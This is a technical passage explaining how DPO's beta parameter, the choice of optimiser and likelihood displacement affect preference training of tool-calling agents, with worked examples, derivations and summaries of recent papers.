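The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the margin. The beta inside $\sigma$ determines how large the margin must become before the weight fades, and the beta in front scales the whole weight. The weight starts at $\beta/2$, so halving beta also halves the first update.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effects of changing beta on chat data with a 4-billion-parameter model. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by its gradient times a fixed learning rate. Across a 20-fold range of beta, the size of the first gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2%. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at a beta of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002. At still lower values,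 the policy stayed close to the reference because the updates were too weak to move it.

A simple model reproduces this shape. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some threshold $\tau$. The margin at that point is

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start and the formula gives no margin. The margin peaks when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and then declines. With $\tau$ at 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov fitted, the formula gives a margin of 0 at a beta of 0.001, about 460 at 0.003, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. These are upper limits, and the measured margins were smaller. The threshold depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the peak's location doesn't carry over to other runs.

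Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which hide much of this effect. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size:

$$\text{update} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is the average gradient, $\hat v$ is the average squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so it cancels. The cancellation is inexact only because of $\epsilon$, which matters only when the gradients are very small. For one 4-billion-parameter model, Kruzhilov estimated that $\epsilon$ would halve the first updates at a beta of about 0.00000065. For betas between 0.01 and 0.2, the cancellation is practically complete.

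Adam cancels the beta that multiplies the gradient but not the one inside $\sigma$. A smaller beta therefore still lets the gradient push the policy at larger margins, so the policy can move further. This may explain why researchers describe the effect of a small beta in opposite ways. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates it with gentle updates that stay close to the reference, which fits SGD at low values of beta. Dutulescu and colleagues associate it with large departures from the reference, which fits their own runs with AdamW.

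The cancellation also requires beta to be a common factor of the whole gradient. It fails if the loss contains another term, such as behaviour cloning, or if beta differs between pairs. SP²DPO deliberately gives each pair its own beta, between 0.03 and 0.3, based on other language models' ratings of the size and certainty of the difference between the two responses. At the start of training, a pair at the top of this range has ten times the weight in the gradient of a pair at the bottom, and Adam can't remove a difference within the same batch. Compared with DPO at a tuned beta, the method improved length-corrected win rates for two of the four models that He and colleagues trained. A similar scheme could give a low beta to doubtful expert–agent pairs, such as two equally sensible lookups, but training would then depend on ratings and no longer be reward-free.

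Loss values at different betas are also not comparable, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. In the earlier example, the update to Mei Davis's agent ended with a margin of 1.386. The loss for that policy is 0.223 at a beta of 1, 0.626 at 0.1 and 0.686 at 0.01. A developer who chose beta by the lowest loss would tend to choose the largest value, even if the policies were identical.

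Models with similar losses can also behave very differently. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and another with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost the same, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. Kruzhilov recommends subtracting $\log 2$ from the loss and dividing by beta, which removes the factor of beta in front of the gradient and makes the loss value reflect the margin. This only shifts and rescales the loss, so it leaves the best policy unchanged and should not improve a well-tuned run. With matched learning rates, the two versions of the loss gave no statistically significant difference in test scores.

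### What sweeps over beta have found

Dutulescu and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter model with seven values of beta from 0.2 to 0.002, using AdamW and the same learning rate each time. DPO's average score over the 11 benchmarks was highest at a beta of about 0.02 and fell sharply below that. At 0.002, the model lost almost all of its ability, and the decline affected all four kinds of task.

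A low beta can work if training pushes the rejected response down less strongly. GAW-PO, the paper's proposed method, gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose gradients resemble those of preferred responses. At a beta of 0.002, where DPO collapsed, GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average of 45.7, and random weights produced 44.5. Roughly halving the push was therefore enough to prevent the collapse. This suggests that DPO fails at a low beta because it keeps pushing the rejected response down long after the model has learned the pair.

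The choice of tokens mattered most for code. On HumanEval+, a test of short programs, GAW-PO scored 75.4, uniform weights 62.4 and random weights 53.9. A wrong tool call, like wrong code, can be mostly correct, so the choice of tokens may matter as much for tool calls.

The best value, 0.02, also depends on the learning rate. The sweep used a rate five times the one Dutulescu and colleagues used for DPO in their main comparison. With smaller steps, the policy would have moved less in the same number of updates, and a lower beta might have been safe.

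In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible kind of damage, confident errors. They asked language models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose geometric mean probability per token was at least 0.95. For an agent, the equivalent would be a wrong tool call with as high a probability as a right one, which a developer could not catch by setting a probability threshold.

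In five model families, the fully trained chat model made between 10 and 35 times as many confident errors as the base model. That increase reflects all of post-training, including SFT, so it is weak evidence about the effect of beta. Two further experiments isolate DPO. In the first, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one pass with betas of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and confident errors became more common as beta fell. In the second, they trained for ten passes over the data, using both ordinary DPO and a version that stops increasing the margin once beta times the margin reaches a cap. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before either kind of training.

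| Passes | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy (%) | Capped: confident errors | Capped: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6 | 1,591 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8 | 1,610 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8 | 1,559 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9 | 1,480 | 47.6 |

One pass of DPO made almost no difference, but repeated passes did damage, as we would expect if the margin has no finite optimum. Huang and colleagues make the same point by noting that the gradient is nonzero at every finite margin, whatever the value of beta.

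The cap has a surprisingly large effect, given that it mostly removes small gradients. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of its next token, and falls towards 1.4 as the reference becomes less certain. Under ordinary DPO, a pair's weight has already dropped to 2% at 3.8, and to 20% at 1.4. Adam may explain why such small gradients matter. When nearly all pairs have small gradients, Adam divides by a small number, so the updates stay fairly large. If Huang and colleagues used Adam, ordinary DPO would have kept changing the model long after it had learned the pairs, while the cap would have brought the gradients of those pairs to exactly zero.

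Dutulescu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, trained on pairs of chat responses, not expert–agent pairs. Chat responses are usually much longer than tool calls and can therefore reach larger margins, so the push on them fades at a lower beta. Suppose a typical chat response has 500 tokens and a typical tool call has 25. If margins grow in proportion to length, a beta of 0.02 for chat responses corresponds to 0.4 for tool calls. If margins grow with the square root of length, it corresponds to about 0.09. This rough conversion suggests that short actions need a higher beta than chat responses, but Agentic-DPO uses a much lower one.

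### Agentic-DPO's beta of 0.008

Chen and Yuille use a beta of 0.008 for every model and benchmark, and do not report trying other values. They also reduce it for longer actions:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^E|,\,|a^A|)}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action. The purpose is to prevent long actions from dominating training merely because they contain more tokens. An action of 25 tokens has an effective beta of 0.0016, and a reply of 400 tokens has 0.0004. If every token contributed equally to the margin, the reply's margin would be 16 times as large and its effective beta a quarter as large, so the product would still be four times as large. The square root is thus a compromise between no correction and SimPO's full average over tokens. Because both actions in a pair share one divisor, any tokens before their first difference still cancel. Under SimPO they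 don't cancel if the two lengths differ.

These values are so low that the weight on a pair's gradient hardly falls as the margin grows. The weight is $\sigma(-\beta_{\text{eff}}h)$, which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when $\beta_{\text{eff}}h$ reaches 2.2. For a 25-token action, that requires a margin of about 1,370. A margin of 10 is enough to turn an agent action that is 148 times as likely as the expert action into one that is 1/148 as likely, and it lowers the weight only to 0.496. A margin of 50 lowers it to 0.48.

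Over this range, the loss is almost a straight line:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_{\text{eff}}h) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta_{\text{eff}}h}{2}$$

At a margin of 50, the exact loss and the straight line differ by less than 0.001. Agentic-DPO therefore pushes the two actions apart with nearly constant force, whether or not the model has already learned the pair. Length scaling then only weights each pair, giving a 400-token reply a quarter of the weight of a 25-token call, and has no practical effect on when the push fades.

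The reference model also has little effect on the gradient, because it enters only through the weight, which stays near 0.5. If another reference shifted a pair's margin by 10, the gradient on a 25-token action would change by less than 1%. Using the base model or the warmed-up checkpoint as the reference should therefore hardly matter to Agentic-DPO. When Chen and Yuille removed the warm-up, accuracy fell to zero, very probably because the starting policy and its samples changed and not because the reference did.

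When the gradient doesn't shrink as the agent learns a pair, something else has to keep the policy from drifting. Kruzhilov found that training with the exact straight-line loss, the limit as beta approaches zero, was less stable than training with any positive beta. Agentic-DPO has two other safeguards. Its filter tends to remove a pair in the next round once the agent has learned it, and its SFT anchor adds a behaviour-cloning loss on the expert action, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5.

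Chen and Yuille state that at the start of preference training, the gradient from the pairs is about an order of magnitude smaller than the gradient from the anchor. Their own formulas give a larger difference in most cases. They treat an action as a single choice from a list and measure gradients with respect to the model's scores for the choices. Suppose the expert action has probability $p$ and the agent action has all the rest. The gradient from the pair then has length $\beta/\sqrt 2$, and the gradient from the anchor has length $\lambda\sqrt 2\,(1-p)$. Their ratio is

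$$\frac{\text{anchor}}{\text{pair}} = \frac{2\lambda(1-p)}{\beta} = 125\,(1-p)$$

With the effective beta of a 25-token action, the ratio becomes $625\,(1-p)$.

| Probability of the expert action | Ratio without length scaling | Ratio for a 25-token action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 312.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

If we ignore length scaling, Chen and Yuille's statement is therefore about right for a state where the agent already takes the expert action 90% of the time. Where the agent is unsure, the anchor is stronger by a factor of hundreds. But the code may differ from the formulas. Many training programs average the cloning loss over tokens, which would divide the last column by 25 and give a ratio of 12.5 at a probability of 0.5, in agreement with the statement.

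If the formulas are correct as printed, it is less clear what produced Agentic-DPO's gains. The published algorithm takes its training batches from the filtered pairs and applies both losses to them, so the anchor seems to give the model more behaviour cloning at the states where it disagrees with the expert. Some of the improvement over SFT could come from this extra training. A run on the same batches without the pair loss would show how much. The pair loss could still matter as its effect accumulates, since its gradient persists when the expert action's probability approaches 1 and the anchor's gradient vanishes.

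The anchor also changes what beta does under Adam. If the pair loss is used alone, beta multiplies the whole gradient and Adam cancels it. Once the anchor is added, beta sets the strength of the pairs relative to cloning, and Adam preserves that ratio. A beta of 0.008 is therefore mild in Agentic-DPO but could be aggressive without an anchor, because Adam would enlarge the weak gradients into full-sized updates. Removing the anchor from an Adam run removes its protection and also strengthens the effect of the pair loss.

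### A procedure for choosing a value

A developer can set the strength of the push and the point where it fades separately by dividing the DPO loss by beta and giving it a weight $w$ of its own:

$$L = -\frac{w}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta h)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{BC}}$$

The push on a pair now starts at $w/2$ for any beta. Without an anchor, $\lambda$ is zero and $w$ can stay at 1. The following steps use this form. They are inferences from the formulas and the chat experiments, so their numbers are starting points.

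1. **Measure the gaps.** Run the warmed-up model on a few hundred pairs and record the log-probability of the expert action minus that of the agent action. Keep short tool calls separate from long replies and from actions with written reasoning.

2. **Decide where the push should fade.** The weight of a pair falls to 0.1 at a margin of $2.2/\beta$. Suppose the median gap is −3 and the expert action should become 20 times as likely as the agent action, which is a gap of 3. The margin is then 6, and beta is about 0.37. If written reasoning makes the median gap −40, the same goal needs a margin of 43 and a beta of about 0.05. If the two groups differ this much, use length scaling or a separate beta for each.

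3. **Set the strength of the pairs.** With an anchor, try a $w$ between a tenth of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$ itself. In the simplified calculation above, equal values give the two losses equal gradients when the expert action has a probability of 0.5.

4. **Sweep beta and the learning rate together.** Try the calculated beta, a value three times as large and a value a third as large, each with two learning rates. Start with one pass over the pairs, since repeated passes did most of the damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

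5. **Compare quantities that don't depend on beta.** On held-out expert states, record the margin, the log-probability of the expert action, the share of the agent's actions that parse, and how often its decision matches the expert's. Sample some of the agent's actions as well, and check whether any action has become far more common than it is in the recordings, like the transfers in the refund example.

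6. **Choose the largest beta that performs about as well as the best one.** A larger beta makes the push fade sooner, which leaves more room for error if training runs longer than planned. Where a test environment exists, use task success to make the final choice, and repeat the leading settings with several random seeds.

Adding or removing the anchor, changing the optimiser, or moving from short calls to actions with written reasoning alters the effect of a given beta, so the sweep needs repeating after any of these changes.

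## Keeping the expert action from losing probability

The DPO loss can improve while the expert action becomes less likely. In Mei Davis's case, where the return call is the expert action and the exchange call the agent action, two very different results of training have the same margin, 1.386, and so the same loss:

| | Return call | Exchange call | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
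| Expert action gains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expert action loses | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.825 |

In the last row, 0.825 of the probability is on actions outside the compared pair: other tool calls, replies, and text that doesn't parse. The agent would now make the right call in one attempt out of ten, half as often as before training.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too.

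### Why separate scores would prevent it

Imagine a model that keeps an independent score $z_a$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Both actions in a pair have the same denominator, so it cancels, and the margin depends only on $z_E - z_A$. A gradient step therefore raises the expert action's score by some small amount $\delta$, lowers the agent action's score by the same amount, and leaves every other score alone. The log-probabilities change by approximately

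$$\Delta\log\pi_E = \delta\,(1-\pi_E+\pi_A), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_A = -\delta\,(1+\pi_E-\pi_A), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_{\text{other}} = \delta\,(\pi_A-\pi_E)$$

The change for the expert action can't be negative, because $\pi_E$ is at most 1, so training such a model on a single pair always makes the expert action more likely. In Mei Davis's case, a margin of 1.386 would take the return call to 0.44, the exchange call to 0.33 and everything else to 0.22. Training such a model on this pair can't cause the collapse to 0.1 and 0.075.

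An action could still lose probability if it were the expert action in one pair and the agent action in another. But Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer lost probability even when they trained on a single pair of one-word answers, so conflicting pairs can't be the whole explanation.

### What a real network shares

A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector $h$ and uses it to score all possible next tokens. The score of token $t$ is the dot product of $h$ and a vector $w_t$ that belongs to that token. A DPO step that raises the score of the expert's token $E$ relative to the agent's token $A$ moves $h$ in the direction $w_E - w_A$, which also changes the score of every other token $t$ in proportion to $w_t\cdot(w_E-w_A)$.

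This crude example uses one number in place of each vector. Suppose "Yes" has the value 2, "No" has −2 and "Never" has −3, and training should make the model prefer "No" to "Never". The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is $-2-(-3) = 1$, so training increases $h$. If $h$ rises by 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | +2 | 0.86 |
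| No (preferred) | 0.85 | −2 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | −3 | 0.003 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more, because "No" is less negative than "Never" and "Yes" is less negative still. A real update also changes the token vectors, which pushes "No" up as in the independent case, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model in which every hidden vector can move independently. The preferred token loses more probability if its vector resembles the rejected token's, and if the vectors of other likely tokens point along $w_E - w_A$. They then tested real models on statements that called for a one-word answer. After brief fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during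 training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

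The last row has the largest fall but the least harm, because the model's answer still agrees with the statement and is only spelled differently. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They also note that DPO often improves chat models in practice, so much of the displacement there may be benign. The same is probably true of an agent's replies to customers, which can be worded in many acceptable ways. Fewer alternatives are acceptable in a tool call, where almost any other item number is wrong.

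### Calls that differ in one argument

Suppose the expert's call returns the water bottle and the agent's call returns the pet bed, and the two calls differ only in the item number. The tool name and order number come before the difference, so they cancel in the loss. At the item number, training pushes the expert's token up and the agent's token down, and both pushes act on the same hidden vector, much as they do for "No" and "Never". The office chair is in the same order, and the model may represent its item number in a similar way, so some of the probability could move to a call that returns the chair.

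The payment method is the same in both calls and comes after the point where they differ. The loss raises its probability after the bottle's number and lowers it after the pet bed's number. The two hidden vectors are nearly alike, so these effects largely cancel, and the remainder could raise or lower the probability of the expert's call.

Pal and colleagues had already blamed pairs of similar texts in *Smaug* (2024). They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues found that this measure did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, the collection of chat pairs. They proposed one based on the model's own hidden vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

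$$\text{CHES} = H_E\cdot H_A - \lVert H_E\rVert^2$$

Here $H_E$ and $H_A$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Three models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores.

The score depends heavily on length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, an expert action of 20 tokens and an agent action of 30 would score $20\times30-20^2=200$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −300. An agent that writes longer reasoning than its expert would therefore produce riskier pairs. Two calls of equal length that differ in one argument would score close to zero.

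Edit distance may still matter for structured output, because chat responses are rarely near-copies of each other. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) describes models that extract labelled passages from patients' messages, trained on pairs that differ by small edits. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious extractions) of 70.2% and IPO gave 54.5%, both below SFT alone. DPO-Positive, the remedy from *Smaug*, scored highest of the existing losses, at 72.4%, and PVminerLLM2's own modified loss reached 81.4%. These are task scores, so they don't establish that displacement caused the drops below SFT, but the task is closer to tool calling than chat is.

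### When both actions are acceptable

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result came from pairs of responses that hardly differed in quality. They trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. The models already refused often, and for more than 70% of the requests both responses in the pair were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The loss had lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and that probability moved to responses that complied with the request.

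Expert–agent pairs have the same problem whenever the agent's action is as good as the expert's. If both ask Mei Davis to confirm the return but word the question differently, lowering the probability of the agent's wording may also lower the probability of asking at all. The agent might then make the return without her consent.

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Keeping 5% to 15% of Agentic-DPO's 3,786 expert actions on StableToolBench would leave roughly 190 to 570 pairs. The filter would probably also remove many pairs whose calls differ in one argument, the pairs that teach an agent to choose the right item.

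In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use such pairs without a margin loss. They make small random changes to the model's output layer and check whether each change raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. They combine the results over many changes to get the direction of the update. A change that lowers both probabilities doesn't count as an improvement, however much it widens the margin. They report better chat models but did not test agents.

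### The squeezing effect

Probability can also drain away because of how a softmax reacts when training lowers something that is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland described this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and called it the squeezing effect. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of token $y$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_y = -\delta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\delta\,\pi_k \;\text{ for every other token } k$$

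The most likely token gains the most. With $\delta$ at 1 and four possible tokens, lowering the least likely one gives:

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| The one training lowers | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The lowered token started with a probability of only 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.10. Nearly all of that gain came from the two tokens in the middle, which training was not meant to change. If the expert would write one of those two tokens, the agent is now less likely to write it.

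This side effect cancels at the first token where the two actions differ, because raising the expert's token has the opposite effect on the same scores. After that point, the model predicts each action's tokens from a different context. Lowering the rest of the agent's action then squeezes the probabilities in the agent's context, and because the network uses the same parameters for both contexts, this can also squeeze the probabilities in the expert's.

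Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduced this loss of probability in a simple classifier, without a language model. They then measured it in Pythia-410M, a small language model, using the Anthropic-HH human preference dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 11.90 on average, and a drop of that size makes a response about 147,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell further, by 26.35, so the margin between the two still improved. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85.

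The drop varied widely between models. On the same data, the preferred responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. For LLaMA-7B, they rose by 1.13 with UltraFeedback. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models, since both have about 7 billion parameters.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would hardly ever produce. The DPO weight should shrink on such pairs, but it often doesn't shrink enough. An action sampled from the agent usually isn't an easy negative at first, but it becomes one after training has lowered its probability. With a beta as small as Agentic-DPO's, the weight barely shrinks as this happens, so training keeps pushing the probability down almost as hard as before.

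### Changing the loss

DPO-Positive adds a term to the DPO loss that penalises the model if the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In Mei Davis's case, it would penalise the fall from 0.2 to 0.1 but not the rise to 0.4, so the two outcomes would no longer have the same loss. Later methods mostly limit how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response instead.

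Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's part of the margin by a gate:

$$h_{\text{gate}} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^E\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^E\mid s)} - g\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^A\mid s)}, \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(p - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate keeps almost all of the downward push on the rejected response when $p$ is 0.2, half of it at 0.1, and 2% at 0.02. The gate value $g$ is treated as a constant at each step, so training can't reduce the loss by changing the gate. Lowering the rejected response's probability now adds less to the margin, so the loss also keeps pushing the preferred response's probability up for longer.

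The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M. Cal-DPO trains the implicit reward towards a fixed target, and DPO-Shift weakens the push on all rejected responses by the same factor.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
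| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin but had quite different effects on the probability of the preferred responses, so a developer who logs only the margin would miss the difference. Gate-DPO made the preferred responses more probable in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that it gives better answers is weaker. On 30 prompts, language-model judges chose the gated models' answers over those of their ungated counterparts in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, and Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks to future work.

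The gate would need adjusting for tool calls. Suppose the model gives every token in a 40-token call a probability of 1, except for one wrong item number, which training has pushed down to one in a million. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is still 0.71, so the gate stays fully open. A second version of the gate, based on the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, would also miss a single bad token. Using the lowest token probability would catch it, but nobody seems to have tried this on agents.

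Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of the falling probability in the penalty from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss. They prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the compared responses. Under that penalty, if some uncompared response has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives each compared response at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This bound comes from $t\log t$, the function that defines the KL divergence, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The function is lowest at $t = 1/e$.

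Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_E}{t_E} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_A}{t_A}\right)\right]$$

where $t_E$ and $t_A$ are the ratios for the expert and agent actions. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality.

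The formula has some awkward consequences for agents. At a beta of 0.1, the loss is 0.61 if the return and exchange calls end at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and 0.20 if they end at 0.1 and 0.075. The worse outcome therefore has the lower loss, whereas DPO's loss is the same for both. The formula must instead protect the expert action by reducing the weight on a pair early, to about 0.1 once the agent action has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. That may be too soon if the agent action started out 148 times as likely as the expert's. The term $\log t_E/t_E$ also peaks at $t_E = e$, so the loss pushes the expert action's probability back down after it reaches 2.7 times its reference value. An expert action that starts at 0.01 would stop rising near 0.027.

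*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives reason for caution about modified losses in general. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, changing only the loss. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found that no variant was significantly better than DPO and that SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

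The best variant was ORPO, whose SFT term helps keep the preferred response's probability from falling. It scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.013, against a corrected threshold of 0.0026). Five runs are too few to confirm a gain of that size, so a modest benefit is still possible. The ranking also depended on the model. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the five offline methods Li tested, scoring 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT.

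### The SFT anchor

The simplest remedy, and the one with direct evidence from language-model agents, is to keep cloning the expert during preference training:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{BC}}$$

The SFT anchor is the added term, equal to the behaviour-cloning loss times a weight $\lambda$. In Mei Davis's case, with beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the total loss is 1.08 if the probability of the return call rises to 0.4 and 1.78 if it falls to 0.1. The anchor needs no extra data and little extra computation, because the DPO loss already uses the expert action's log-probability.

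Chen and Yuille argue that the anchor doesn't work against the preference loss. They rely on the match described earlier between the first DPO update and behaviour cloning, which holds if the agent actions are random samples from the reference:

$$\nabla_z L_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z L_{\text{BC}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

where $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions.

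This exact match holds only at the start. Once training has changed the policy, the pairs have different margins and weights, and the cloning gradient depends on the current policy instead of the reference. Agentic-DPO breaks the match even at the first update, because it uses the most probable mistake as the agent action instead of a random sample. The two gradients still point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.97 if the exchange is always the rejected action and everything else counts as one action. Chen and Yuille prove for this case that a small step on the combined loss still brings the policy closer to the expert.

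The larger problem is that the proof assumes every action has its own independent score. Under that assumption, training on a single pair can't lower the expert action's probability, even without an anchor. The proposition shows that the two losses are compatible in such a model, but not that the anchor keeps the expert action from losing probability in a network with shared features.

The experiments are more informative. The table gives accuracy on StableToolBench, averaged over three runs.

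| Training | Qwen, 2 billion parameters (%) | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with rewritten copies, no pairs | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO without the anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |

Without the anchor, both models did about 10 points worse than with cloning alone. Agentic-DPO's warm-up is the same kind of cloning, so training on the pairs seems to have made a working model worse. Results also varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.8 points against 1.3 and 1.8 for the full method.

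Displacement is a plausible cause, but the ablation measured accuracy, not the probability of the expert actions. Removing the anchor also removes a lot of extra cloning and, with an optimiser like Adam, makes the updates from the pairs much larger. Chen and Yuille used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 throughout, so the best value is unknown.

Razin and colleagues tested a similar term on their refusal data. It prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further. The term keeps the expert's text from losing probability but leaves the misleading comparison in the training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also reports that, on chat data, changing how training handles difficult pairs gave better results than DPO-Positive or an added SFT term.

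### What an anchor leaves exposed

An anchor protects the actions in the training data, but other abilities can still suffer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times on 647 pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO and an SFT term of weight 0.5. In 200 pairs, the rejected response was the right tool call with the wrong tool name. In the other 447, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its figures and dates.

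The anchor kept the probabilities of the preferred responses almost unchanged, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering the probabilities of the rejected ones. By the end of training, a typical token in a rejected response was about a million times less likely than under the reference model.

Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from a filing, by 3.52 points at writing tool calls in JSON, a structured text format, and by 30 points at answering with one of five fixed labels. No training pair covered the labels, and their short format was the least like the long answers that training favoured. But the pairs didn't cover field extraction either, so missing coverage can't fully explain the 30-point drop.

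Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether that term reduced this damage or which part of the loss caused it. Yuan also tested only one model and trained only a small fraction of its parameters. In a shop's agent, training on tool calls and long replies could similarly damage a short output that the pairs never include, such as a code that routes the customer to a department.

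### The same problem in continuous control

Displacement is easiest to picture when an action is a number, such as how hard a simulated robot pushes with one joint. Suppose the policy draws this number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean $\mu$ that starts at 0.8. If the expert's action is 1.0 and the agent's is 0.8, the margin is $5\,(\mu - 0.8)$.

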